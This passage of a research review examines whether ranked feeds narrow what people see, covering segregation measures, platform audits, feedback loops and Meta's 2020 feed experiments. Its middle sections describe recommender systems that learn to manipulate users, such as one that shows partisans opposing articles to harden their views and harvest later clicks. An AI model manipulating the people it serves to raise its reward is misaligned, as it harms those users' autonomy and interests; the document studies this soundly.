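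Parts of both audits support this reply. Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall and enjoyed them a little more, and on X their likes and reposts matched their values. People can also want to see a post that clashes with their values. Someone who cares about nature may want to know that a senator plans to open a forest to drilling, and to argue with him about it. Epstein and colleagues compared posts with users' general values, so their results cannot show whether users wanted to see a particular post.

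But the 2023 audit did ask users about particular tweets, and they rated the political ones in the ranked feed lower. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* suggests how both sides could be partly right. It compares recommending what people actually want with recommending what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose what they actually wanted, and they enjoyed it more, but afterwards they were less likely to feel their time had been well spent and less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

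On this evidence, engagement reflects a real interest, but one that conflicts with another of the same person's preferences. Some newer recommender models try to represent this conflict. The finding about using the service again is less certain. It is based on what people said they would do, whereas in the company experiments that Cunningham summarises, people with engagement-ranked feeds came back more often.

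## Whether feeds narrow what people see

Researchers studying whether feeds narrow what people see need to measure how much political groups differ in where they get their news. *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) applied the isolation index, a measure from research on racial segregation, to the audiences of news outlets. Later studies of Facebook use the same index, and some of their disagreements arise from differences in how they apply it.

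### The isolation index

The researcher first works out what share of each outlet's visits come from conservatives, leaving out people who call themselves neither conservative nor liberal. A person's conservative exposure is the average of these shares over the outlets they visit. The index is the average conservative exposure of conservatives minus that of liberals:

index = Σ (cⱼ / C) × sⱼ − Σ (lⱼ / L) × sⱼ

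Here cⱼ and lⱼ are the numbers of visits to outlet j by conservatives and liberals, C and L are the totals across all outlets, and sⱼ is the conservative share of visits to outlet j, cⱼ / (cⱼ + lⱼ). The index is 0 if both groups divide their visits among outlets in the same way. It is 1, or 100 percentage points, if they never visit the same outlet.

Suppose conservatives and liberals each make 100 visits to two newspapers. Conservatives make 70 visits to the Herald and 30 to the Globe, and liberals do the reverse. The Herald's conservative share is then 70% and the Globe's is 30%. Conservatives have an average exposure of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58%, and liberals have 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30 = 42%. The index is the difference between these averages, 16 points.

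Gentzkow and Shapiro found an index of 7.5 points for American online news in 2009. The index was 1.8 for broadcast television news, 3.3 for cable and 10.4 for national newspapers, but 18.7 for people's neighbourhoods and 30.3 for the people they trusted. The last two figures are only roughly comparable with the others because they come from a survey that asked how many strongly liberal and strongly conservative people each respondent knew. Still, online news separated people more than television did and probably much less than their friendships did.

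Extreme sites existed, but few people relied on them. Visitors to rushlimbaugh.com were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited nytimes.com. Gentzkow and Shapiro also found no sign that segregation had increased since 2004. Their data predate Twitter's ranked feed, so they are a baseline for later studies but provide little evidence about ranking.

The index measures only what people encounter. Researchers have tested effects on attitudes separately, by cutting like-minded sources from feeds or deliberately creating filter bubbles.

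### Counting outlets or articles

The same visits can produce very different results if the researcher counts articles instead of outlets. Suppose that at both newspapers in the example, every conservative visitor reads the opinion column and every liberal visitor reads the news report. No article then has readers from both sides, and the index rises from 16 points to 100.

Something like this happens on social media, where people follow accounts that pick out individual articles. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) studied political links shared on Twitter in 2017 and 2018 and on Facebook between 2017 and early 2021. It scored each outlet and each article from −1, if only Democrats shared it, to 1, if only Republicans did. An outlet with a moderate average score can have two separate audiences for different articles. The Wall Street Journal scored a fairly moderate −0.34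 on Twitter, but its articles with the most Republican audiences were mostly conservative opinion pieces, while those with the most Democratic audiences were news reports that reflected badly on Republicans.

The outlets that looked most neutral had scores that misdescribed their articles most often. By contrast, at the New York Times, which had a clearly left-leaning audience, only 5% of articles had an audience substantially different from the paper's average. When Green and colleagues asked people to judge which party would like an article, the judgements correlated at 0.75 with the article's score and at 0.55 with the outlet's. Article scores therefore reflect political appeal, and studies that score outlets probably understate segregation on social media.

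Counting articles also has a drawback, because finer units make it easier to find separate audiences. If two newspapers report the same speech in nearly the same words, and conservatives read one report while liberals read the other, the article-level index is 100 even though both groups have learned the same thing.

### Facebook's news audience in 2014 and 2020

Facebook (2015) studied American users who stated their politics, comparing the news their friends shared with the news their feeds showed them from July 2014 to January 2015. Of the hard news that friends shared, 29.5% came from the other side of politics, compared with 28.5% of what people saw in their feeds and 24.9% of what they clicked on. Ranking lowered the share by one percentage point, and clicking lowered it by another 3.6. Clicks partly reflect ranking as well as choice, because people are more likely to click on items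 near the top of the feed.

In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on a much larger scale, using aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. They found that liberal and conservative audiences were highly segregated, and that segregation rose from the news people could have seen to the news they saw, and again to the news they engaged with. They also found that a substantial part of the news on Facebook had only conservative readers, and that this part contained most of the stories Meta's fact-checkers rated false. No comparable part had only liberal readers.

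The claim that ranking increased segregation depends on measuring segregation by outlet. Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, points out that the same study's figures for individual articles show no rise from potential to actual exposure. Messing is a former Facebook researcher who worked on the 2015 study, so he has a stake, but anyone can check his argument against the published figures.

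An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose conservatives' friends share a right-wing YouTube video and a Fox News article, while liberals' friends share a left-wing YouTube video and an MSNBC article. No item reaches both sides, so the article-level index is 100. The outlet-level index is only 50, because YouTube has a mixed audience. If the ranking then drops all YouTube links, the outlet-level index rises to 100, although neither side has lost any items from the other. Messing suggests that Facebook may have ranked links to mixed sites such as YouTube and Reddit below other links, though he does not show that it did.

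At the article level, ranking slightly increased segregation for links posted by users and pages and reduced it for links posted in groups, with an average effect of about zero. But overall segregation was far higher at this level than at the outlet level. The 2020 data therefore strongly suggest that Facebook's users read different political news, but give little evidence that its ranking created a filter bubble.

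Most of the separation came from which friends, pages and groups people were connected to. Facebook also recommends these connections, but the comparison starts with the posts they made available, so it doesn't measure how much the recommendations separated people. Both studies also cover a period when Facebook drew much more on friends and followed pages than it does now.

### What Google shows and what people click

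Pariser's original example of a filter bubble was Google's personalised search. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) tested it with American volunteers during the 2018 and 2020 elections. A browser extension saved more than 100,000 pages of search results in 2018 and more than 220,000 in 2020. The researchers also recorded which results people followed and which news sites they visited in their browsing overall. They scored outlets from −1 to 1 by which party's supporters shared them on Twitter, and gave more weight to results near the top of the page.

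| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News in all their browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups much the same news, but each group favoured its own side when choosing what to read. The small difference in results came partly from what people searched for. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly different news from independents, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the content of their queries.

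Unreliable news followed a similar pattern. In 2020 it appeared on 0.72% of the average participant's results pages but made up 1.86% of the news they visited overall. Just 12% of participants accounted for 90% of visits to unreliable news.

Because the study scored outlets rather than individual articles, it could have missed search showing Republicans and Democrats different articles from the same newspaper. Green and colleagues think this matters less outside social media, because the articles people see there aren't picked out by accounts they follow. The study is good evidence against a partisan filter bubble in search as it worked in 2018 and 2020.

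These results may not apply to AI chat assistants, a newer source of news. A search engine returns a page of links, so a researcher can record which ones the user ignored. An assistant usually gives a single written answer, which leaves the user fewer sources to choose from and makes the wording of the question more important. Someone who asks why a policy failed may get a more one-sided answer than someone who asks whether it failed. An assistant could therefore increase selective exposure even if its answers to neutral questions were balanced. It could also reduce selective exposure by including objections that the user would never have clicked on. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to an assistant or a search engine, then compare the questions they ask and the range of views they read.

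### Separating choice from recommendation on YouTube

Earlier studies of YouTube reached different conclusions. Audits in which people or simulated accounts only followed recommendations found that the recommendations leaned to one side politically. Studies of real viewers found that their consumption of radical videos did not grow over time, on average, and closely matched what they looked at elsewhere on the web. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) explains that neither approach settles the question, because neither shows what viewers would have watched without recommendations. Even if an audit finds that recommendations lead to extreme videos, viewers might have ended up somewhere more extreme without them.

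Their method combines the two. They took the viewing histories of real Americans between October 2021 and December 2022 and gave each history to four simulated accounts. All four watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each. One account then continued with the next 60 videos the real person had watched. Another always chose the top recommendation in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and calculated:

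preference = partisanship of the real viewer's path − partisanship of the recommended path

If the real viewer's videos average 0.15 to the right and the recommended ones average 0.05, the difference of 0.10 counts as the viewer's preference. A negative difference would mean the recommendations were more partisan than the viewer.

Across 125 viewing histories, following the recommendations led to less partisan videos, on average, than the ones people actually watched. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for people who watched the most far-right content. Another test with far-left viewers gave similar results. When an account with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

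These results are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube was pushing its most partisan viewers toward more extreme videos at that time. They are weaker evidence about how those viewers became partisan. The real person's path already included videos that YouTube had recommended, so the method compares a viewer who sometimes chose for themselves with an account that never did. If recommendations had shifted someone's preferences years before, the method would treat those preferences as the person's own. The findings also apply only to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce borderline content, and researchers can no longer run the same test on the older system.

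*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, November 2026) examined what YouTube recommends when it has no information about the viewer, using data from the 2022 French presidential campaign. In more than 12,000 sessions, a simulated viewer with no history opened a random video in YouTube's French news section and let autoplay run for four more. The recommendations favoured independent creators over the press and radio, and disproportionately featured politicians from the far left and far right. This imbalance persisted in later recommendations within each session.

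Whether this selection is "disproportionate" also depends on the baseline. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, Marine Le Pen and Éric Zemmour, the leading candidates usually placed at those two ends, together won just over half of the first-round vote that year. The audit does not contradict Hosseinmardi and colleagues, since a selection can lean towards the extremes for a new viewer and still be more moderate than what a committed partisan would choose. It also concerns selection more than narrowing, because a viewer without a history sees politicians from both ends.

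### TikTok in 2025 and 2026

TikTok relies less on followed accounts than Facebook did in 2020, so its recommender system has more control over what people see. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 simulated American accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model classified each video by whether it matched the account's interests. Each account watched, liked and bookmarked every match and skipped the rest.

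In one group of 32 accounts, each account first searched for and watched 25 videos on one side of a contested topic. It then used the main feed for about an hour a day over 15 days, where it also welcomed cooking videos. The eight accounts for each topic received very different amounts of what they had searched for:

| Topic | Videos on the topic over 15 days |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
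| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Cooking came to dominate the feed for the last three topics but never overtook politics. TikTok may have been limiting misinformation, but this could explain only part of the result, because half the climate accounts were looking for videos that supported action on climate change. Popularity doesn't fully explain it either, since the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics had been used a similar number of times.

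In the TikTok audit, test accounts that had shown interest in one side of US politics mostly received videos from that side, and this held equally for left and right. Critics of filter bubbles worry about this pattern, but these accounts gave an unusually clear signal by skipping every video from the other side. A real person sometimes watches one to the end. The audit shows that TikTok responds to a strong signal, but it probably overstates how one-sided an ordinary user's feed becomes.

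Pecher and colleagues also set up four accounts that engaged equally with both sides. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), the political videos shown to these accounts started at around −0.7 and moved to −0.8. Audits of TikTok during the 2024 election had instead found a tilt towards the right. Four accounts over nine days in January 2026 cannot establish a lasting bias, and the researchers suggest that the leftward tilt may reflect events in the United States at the time. Because these audits found opposite tilts, no single audit should be assumed to describe how TikTok always works.

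People watching the same video may also see different discussions beneath it. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) compared the comments that TikTok showed in April 2025 to left-leaning, right-leaning and new accounts on 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 election. The groups saw almost the same set of top comments, but the order differed markedly on a quarter of the videos. Order matters because TikTok's website shows only five or six comments at a time. Yan and Wu also looked more closely at five videos and found some signs that accounts saw comments from their own side first, though not on every video.

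In their pilot, accounts that passively watched many partisan videos did not receive a clearly partisan feed. TikTok treated the accounts differently only after they searched for partisan channels by name. Together with Pecher and colleagues' results, this suggests that active signals such as searches and likes cause much of the narrowing. Yan and Wu cite similar evidence from an analysis of data donated by 347 real TikTok users, in which following and liking led to more uniform feeds.

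### Why the reviews disagree

Hartmann and colleagues attribute the field's disagreement to differences in measurement. Studies that looked at whether people connect with others like themselves, or that used computational methods on social media data, often found echo chambers. Studies of the content people were exposed to, and surveys of their wider media use, tended not to. In an earlier review of 55 studies, Terren and Borge similarly found that digital records of behaviour showed echo chambers but people's own reports did not.

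Studies of a single feed and studies of everything a person sees can reach different conclusions about the same person and both be right. Suppose someone spends ten minutes a day on a feed where 90% of the political content comes from their own side, and an hour watching television news where half does. A study of the feed would find an echo chamber. Weighted by time, the like-minded share across the whole day is (0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 60) / 70, or about 56%. The 90% figure is the relevant one for judging the platform, but the 56% figure is more relevant to whether the person is cut off from other views.

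People may not remember or notice how one-sided their reading was, which weakens their own reports. Network data show whom people follow, but following someone doesn't mean seeing their posts, and most people also hear from others they don't follow. Records of what appeared on the screen avoid both problems, so this section gives the Facebook and Google studies more weight, even though there are few of them.

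The reviews are also limited by which studies exist. Hartmann and colleagues warn that journals may be less willing to publish studies that find no echo chamber. Much of the research comes from the United States, where researchers can sort people into two political camps. In a country with five or six parties, a feed might hide some of them and still look balanced between left and right. Hartmann and colleagues covered research published up to the end of 2023 and found little on short-video platforms such as TikTok.

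## Feedback loops between the feed, its users and the people who post

Platforms train recommender systems on clicks that earlier recommendations influenced. A user who sees more of something may come to want more of it, click on it more often, and so be shown still more. Studies of narrowing usually treat what a user wants as fixed, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did with their YouTube viewers. There is another loop with the people who post, who can see which of their posts spread and may write more like those.

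Research on preference shift relies heavily on simulations, in which invented users change their tastes according to rules the researchers wrote. A simulation can show that a feedback loop would cause drift if people behaved as those rules assume, and which designs would make the drift worse. There is less evidence on whether people do behave that way.

### How a ranker can shift preferences without planning to

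Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model the loop for a single user. Let μₜ be the user's interest in a topic at time t, positive if they like it and negative if they dislike it. In the simplest version, each time the system shows the topic, the interest changes to:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k) μₜ + b

Here k measures how strongly exposure builds on existing interest, and b is a constant push in one direction. The chance of a click at interest μ is 1 / (1 + e^−μ), which is 50% when μ is 0.

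Suppose a user starts with an interest of 0.50 in politics and 0.40 in cooking. For both topics, k is 0.2 and b is 0. The system always shows the topic with the higher chance of a click, and interest in the other topic does not change.

| Times shown politics | Interest in politics | Chance of a click on politics | Chance of a click on cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 62% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 65% | 60% |
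| 2 | 0.72 | 67% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 70% | 60% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 74% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 78% | 60% |

The gap has grown from two percentage points to 18, although the system simply chose the best next item each time. The outcome also depends on what the system showed first. If it had shown cooking for the first two rounds, interest in cooking would have reached 0.58, and the same rule would have kept showing cooking. In either case, the click record would look like good evidence that the system had found what the user liked best.

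The result depends on the sign of k. If people tire of a topic, so that k is −0.2, interest in politics falls to 0.40 after one showing, the same as cooking, and the system starts to alternate between the two. In general, interest settles at −b/k when k is between −2 and 0. When k is positive, interest moves away from that point, rising if it started above and falling if it started below.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest degenerate when it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that this also happens in a version of their model with random changes, under mathematically mild conditions. Roughly, interest above some level must always have some chance of rising further, and interest below that level must always have some chance of falling further. The proof does not show that real people meet these conditions.

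They also ran a simulation in which a system showed one user five items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 steps. Each time the user clicked or didn't click, their interest changed by a small amount that differed between items. Four of the five selection methods soon narrowed to the five items that exposure reinforced most. The fifth, random selection, didn't narrow, but it still slowly moved the user's interests. Better predictions made the drift faster. A system that knew the user's interests exactly caused more drift than two systems that had to learn them by trial and error. A little random noise also sped up the drift by uncovering items whose appeal grew quickly, and only larger amounts slowed it.

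The best remedies in the simulation were continual random exploration and a steady supply of new items, so that no item appeared too often. The constant flow of new posts on social feeds may not provide the second remedy, because an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, and a thousand new posts about politics still belong to the same category.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic simulation, built from records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening. Simulated users took a recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise chose for themselves, and the system retrained periodically on the results. By the end of the simulation, users who relied more on recommendations had consumed a wider range of items. But at any fixed level of reliance, each user's range shrank over time. Comparing users at a single moment can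 therefore make recommendations appear to broaden taste even while each user's range is narrowing.

Recommendations may not explain all of that narrowing. When simulated users relied on them more heavily, the overall level of variety changed but the long-run decline did not. When these users chose for themselves, they drew 40% of their options from what they already consumed most, so some of the decline may come from habits the researchers built into the simulation.

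### Why planning ahead creates an incentive to change users

The ranker in the worked example optimises only one step ahead. Reinforcement learning instead trains a system to maximise its total reward over a series of recommendations. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) reports that Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use this method.

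Conspiracy videos can serve as a third topic in the example. The user's interest in them starts at only 0.20, which gives a 55% chance of a click, but it grows quickly because k is 0.5. A one-step ranker never shows them. Neither does a system that plans five rounds ahead, because politics would bring 3.38 expected clicks and conspiracy videos 3.13. Over ten rounds, however, conspiracy videos would bring 7.82 and politics 7.66. A system that plans that far ahead therefore shows conspiracy videos, accepting fewer clicks at first because the user will eventually click almost every time.

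Researchers say such a system has an incentive to change its users, meaning that changing them would raise its score, whether or not anybody intended that. People with strong, settled tastes are easier to please than people with mild and varied ones, so the incentive is often to make users more predictable. The one-step ranker also changed the user's taste, but only as a side effect, because it would have chosen the same items if tastes never changed.

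Kasirzadeh and Evans use this contrast to define user tampering. A system exploits tampering if it sometimes recommends something different than it would have after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. In their simulation, a system recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. They assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisans more partisan, and so more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

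With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. It then switched to left-wing articles for the rest of the session and received the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whose preferences it could not change, it recommended what they already liked.

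A much cruder method got about as many clicks by making ten random recommendations and then sticking with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced manipulation even though a less manipulative policy got similar results. Ruling out manipulation would therefore have lost few clicks in this simulation. The manipulative strategy works only if seeing the other side hardens people's views. If their views didn't change, the system would lose clicks in the second quarter without gaining any later in return.

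Using only one-step rankers, which are trained on current reward alone, can fail as a remedy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes tests of learning systems on a simple game in which a player that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one extra point in the next round. A learner trained only on its current reward should never cooperate, and simple learners hardly ever did. But when the researchers trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, the learners often cooperated, although each one's own training still ignored future reward. Learners that cooperated tended to survive because, when they were compared, they were usually collecting the extra point from having cooperated in the previous round.

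Selecting among learners had a similar effect on a simulated news site, where showing an article increased interest in its topic and users who disliked what they saw gradually left. Predictions became more accurate, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between separate groups of users, so that no learner could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not on the news site.

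Platforms do something comparable when they test several rankers and keep whichever brings the most users back. Each ranker may be optimized only for the next step, but the company is selecting for long-run effects, including any that come from changing users. Krueger and colleagues did not simulate company experiments, so this is an analogy. It is still a reason not to be much reassured when a platform says it ranks only by immediate predictions.

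### Predicting preference shifts and penalising them

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, think that keeping systems short-sighted would not be enough, because even rankers that optimize only one step ahead can cause unwanted shifts in users' preferences. They propose that designers predict how a system will shift preferences before releasing it, and train it to avoid unwanted shifts, an idea first published in *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021).

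The prediction comes from a neural network trained on logs of what past users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences and uses them to predict the next choice. To test a new ranker, designers let it make a recommendation, treat the network's predicted choice as the user's real one, and repeat. They can then see how a whole population's preferences would change.

Deciding which shifts are unwanted is harder. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a good change. They instead set up a trusted region around two reference points, the preferences a user began with and the preferences the user would have developed with a feed of random items. They use the random feed as a rough stand-in for having no recommender at all. The training goal then has three parts, which their experiments weighted equally:

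goal = value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by random-feed preferences

An item scores well if it would appeal to the user as they are, as they were, and as they would have become without personalisation. The researchers tested this on simulated users, with these results:

| Ranker | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
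|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon system got the most engagement, but it changed users' preferences so much that its recommendations would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The penalty fixed this but cut the system's engagement by 30%, to 8% below that of the ordinary one-step ranker. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company whose revenue depends on engagement might disagree. The method still worked when the system was trained on the network's predictions instead of on the simulated users.

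The test favoured the idea because Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that certain tastes made users more predictable, which a long-horizon system could exploit. Their method also depends on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Real people may change for reasons that click logs don't record, such as losing a job or talking to a neighbour.

The method also faces an objection of principle, because someone who discovers opera through a good recommendation has left the trusted region just as much as someone who has become obsessed with conspiracy videos. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. Krueger and colleagues would usually prefer to remove a system's incentive to change people rather than reward it for keeping them the same, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

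Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people always form their preferences partly through interaction with their surroundings, so there is no untouched set of preferences to protect. They say designers should instead ask whether a person would endorse a change in their preferences on reflection, whether it rests on good information, and whether it came about without manipulation. This is a better goal than keeping preferences unchanged, but it is much harder to calculate than distance from a random feed.

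### Whether real users drift

Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, propose an explanation for why YouTube audits have found a pull towards extreme videos that does not appear in records of real viewers. They too test their explanation in a simulation, with 600 users ranging from far left to far right and a system that recommended items similar users had consumed.

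When users picked at random from the recommendations, they saw a growing share of extreme items. For those who started with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users chose according to their tastes, they never took extreme items more often than they would have from the whole catalogue, and on average they took fewer. Extreme items appealed strongly to a few people and hardly at all to the rest, so most users passed them over, which gave the system little basis for recommending them again. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that the same would happen with other niche topics, such as Japanese carpentry.

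This is a good reason to be wary of audits whose accounts click on whatever appears, but it is weak evidence against drift because the simulated users' tastes never change. Records of real viewers are more useful. Studies that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite found that people often arrive at extreme YouTube videos from other websites, and that these videos are not common in long sessions driven by recommendations. If exposure built an appetite for them as quickly as in the worked example, people should watch more of them as a session goes on.

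Strong, widespread drift towards extreme videos on YouTube therefore looks unlikely. But these records are less informative about milder changes, such as a growing taste for angry commentary, or about changes that take years, since a session lasts only hours. Recommendations can also lead people to follow new accounts, as Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026) reports for X, and this changes what the feed draws on even if nobody's taste changes.

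### How ranking changes what people post

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that the debate about whether feeds change their readers has missed their effect on the people who post. Ranking rewards some messages, posters learn which ones spread, and the supply of information gradually changes. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment". The term fits because supply can change even if no individual learns anything. Accounts whose posts spread gain followers and keep posting, while others give up.

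The article is a commentary, and nobody has established how large the effect is. But some creators study each release of X's code, which suggests that posters pay attention to ranking.

A modest advantage in ranking can greatly change what people post if it lasts. Suppose 10% of posts are provocative, and ranking gives each of these 20% more views than a calm post. Every month, posters adjust what they write in proportion to the views each kind received. The ratio of provocative to calm posts then grows by a factor of 1.2 a month. It starts at 1 to 9 and reaches about 1 to 1 after a year, when about half of all posts are provocative. Real posters would adjust less neatly. Many care about their reputation or about being right, some would write the same thing however few people read it, and platforms can demote a style once it becomes a nuisance.

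Whether this increases misinformation depends on what draws engagement. The basic ranking formula has no term for truth, so a false claim gains an advantage only if people react to it more than to accurate posts on the same subject. When they do, posters who want a larger audience have less reason to check their facts. Chronological feeds also create an incentive, to post often, and newspapers competed for readers long before ranked feeds existed. Ranked feeds differ mainly in how quickly and precisely each poster can learn what worked.

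People may also absorb the language of a feed without trying to get their posts promoted. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied this on Bluesky, a social network where users can opt into feeds that other people run. It examined users who began to engage with one of three feeds: News, Science, or Blacksky, which centres on Black users. It matched them with users who never engaged with that feed but had previously posted at similar rates and in similar language. The matched samples ranged from about 115,000 people for Science to 195,000 for Blacksky.

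After users began engaging with a feed, their posts were closer in meaning to it than the matched group's posts were, by 0.51 standard deviations (s.d.) for Science, 0.40 for News and 0.19 for Blacksky. Their style was also closer, by 0.27 to 0.43 s.d. Angry words were about 36% more common among people who engaged with News or Blacksky, but the difference was only 0.14 s.d. for News and 0.13 for Blacksky.

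Pal and colleagues treat these differences as effects of the feeds, but the design cannot establish this because users were not assigned at random. Someone who becomes interested in science will probably start reading the Science feed and writing about science at about the same time, and matching users on earlier posts cannot rule that out. The study also counted commenting on a feed's posts as engagement, and a comment on a scientific post is likely to sound scientific. The results for anger are the least secure because, even after matching, the groups differed on earlier characteristics by up to 0.13 s.d. for News and 0.21 s.d. for Blacksky, which is about as large as the differences in anger. The study makes it plausible that people pick up the language of their feeds, but it did not measure whether ranking rewarded them for doing so.

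### Why experiments on individual users miss changes in supply

Clementson argues that ranking could seriously damage the supply of information even if experiments find mixed effects on what individuals believe. In the example of the provocative posts, half of all posts are provocative after a year. Suppose researchers then randomly assign some readers to a chronological feed and leave the rest with the ranked one. Provocative posts would make up 50% of what the chronological readers see and about 54% of what the others see, because ranking still gives these posts 20% more views. The researchers would find a difference of less than five percentage points. But the share was 10% before ranking began, so ranking has raised it by 44 points for people with the ranked feed and by 40 for people without it.

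The experiment would be sound, and its result would be right for a reader deciding which feed to use. But it could not detect the larger change, because both groups would be reading posts by people who wrote for the ranked feed. The same problem could hide a benefit if ranking had led people to write clearer or more useful posts.

A longer experiment would not solve this while most of the audience kept the ordinary ranking. Researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read one another, such as the speakers of one language, and wait long enough for posters to notice. Comparing a platform before and after it changes its ranking is easier, but elections, wars and new users also change what people post.

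## Experiments with the platforms' own feeds

Experiments on individual users miss changes in what everyone else posts, but they are the best way to learn whether a feed changes the attitudes of the person reading it. In the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, academics and Meta researchers altered the feeds of consenting users around the presidential election and found no measurable effect on polarization. In 2023 a team working without X's cooperation found that turning on X's ranking moved opinions in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back. Meta's participants had all been using ranked feeds before the experiments began, so the Meta results may miss effects that ranking had already had on them.

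### Meta's experiments during the 2020 election

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side, with 15 colleagues. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had shaped the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

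Meta advertised the study to 14.6 million Facebook users at the top of their feeds, and 193,880 users (1.3%) agreed to take part. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, some participants received an altered feed while a control group kept the ordinary one. Participants answered surveys before and after the election.

Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led two of the experiments. One gave participants a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram, and the other removed all reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes another experiment, with 23,377 Facebook users. Facebook lowered the rank of everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, including posts unrelated to politics.

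All three changes altered what people saw on Facebook. The figures come from Nyhan and colleagues, from Iyer, and from the research team's summary, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

| | Ordinary feed | Chronological | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
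| Content from the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Change in political content | – | +15% | almost −20% | slight fall |
| Change in content from untrustworthy sources | – | +69% | −31% | −28% |
| Change in time on Facebook | – | −21% | −5% | not significant |

The last column uses a narrower definition of untrustworthy sources, limited to those that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation.

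The chronological feed cut uncivil posts by 43%, but it showed more political content and much more from untrustworthy sources. Removing reshares cut political news by more than half, including news from reliable outlets, and participants ended up knowing less about current events. That loss of knowledge was not statistically distinguishable from zero once the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users as a whole.

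Guess and colleagues had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce both affective and issue polarization. It reduced neither, and it had no significant effect on political knowledge or turnout. Removing reshares did not change polarization, trust in the media or belief in the election's legitimacy. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant effect on any of eight main outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

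Nyhan and colleagues' estimates were precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more on all eight outcomes, and seven of the eight were within 0.03 s.d. of zero. They also ran 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as liberals, conservatives and people with especially one-sided feeds, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, from the same project, also reports a null result from removing political advertisements.

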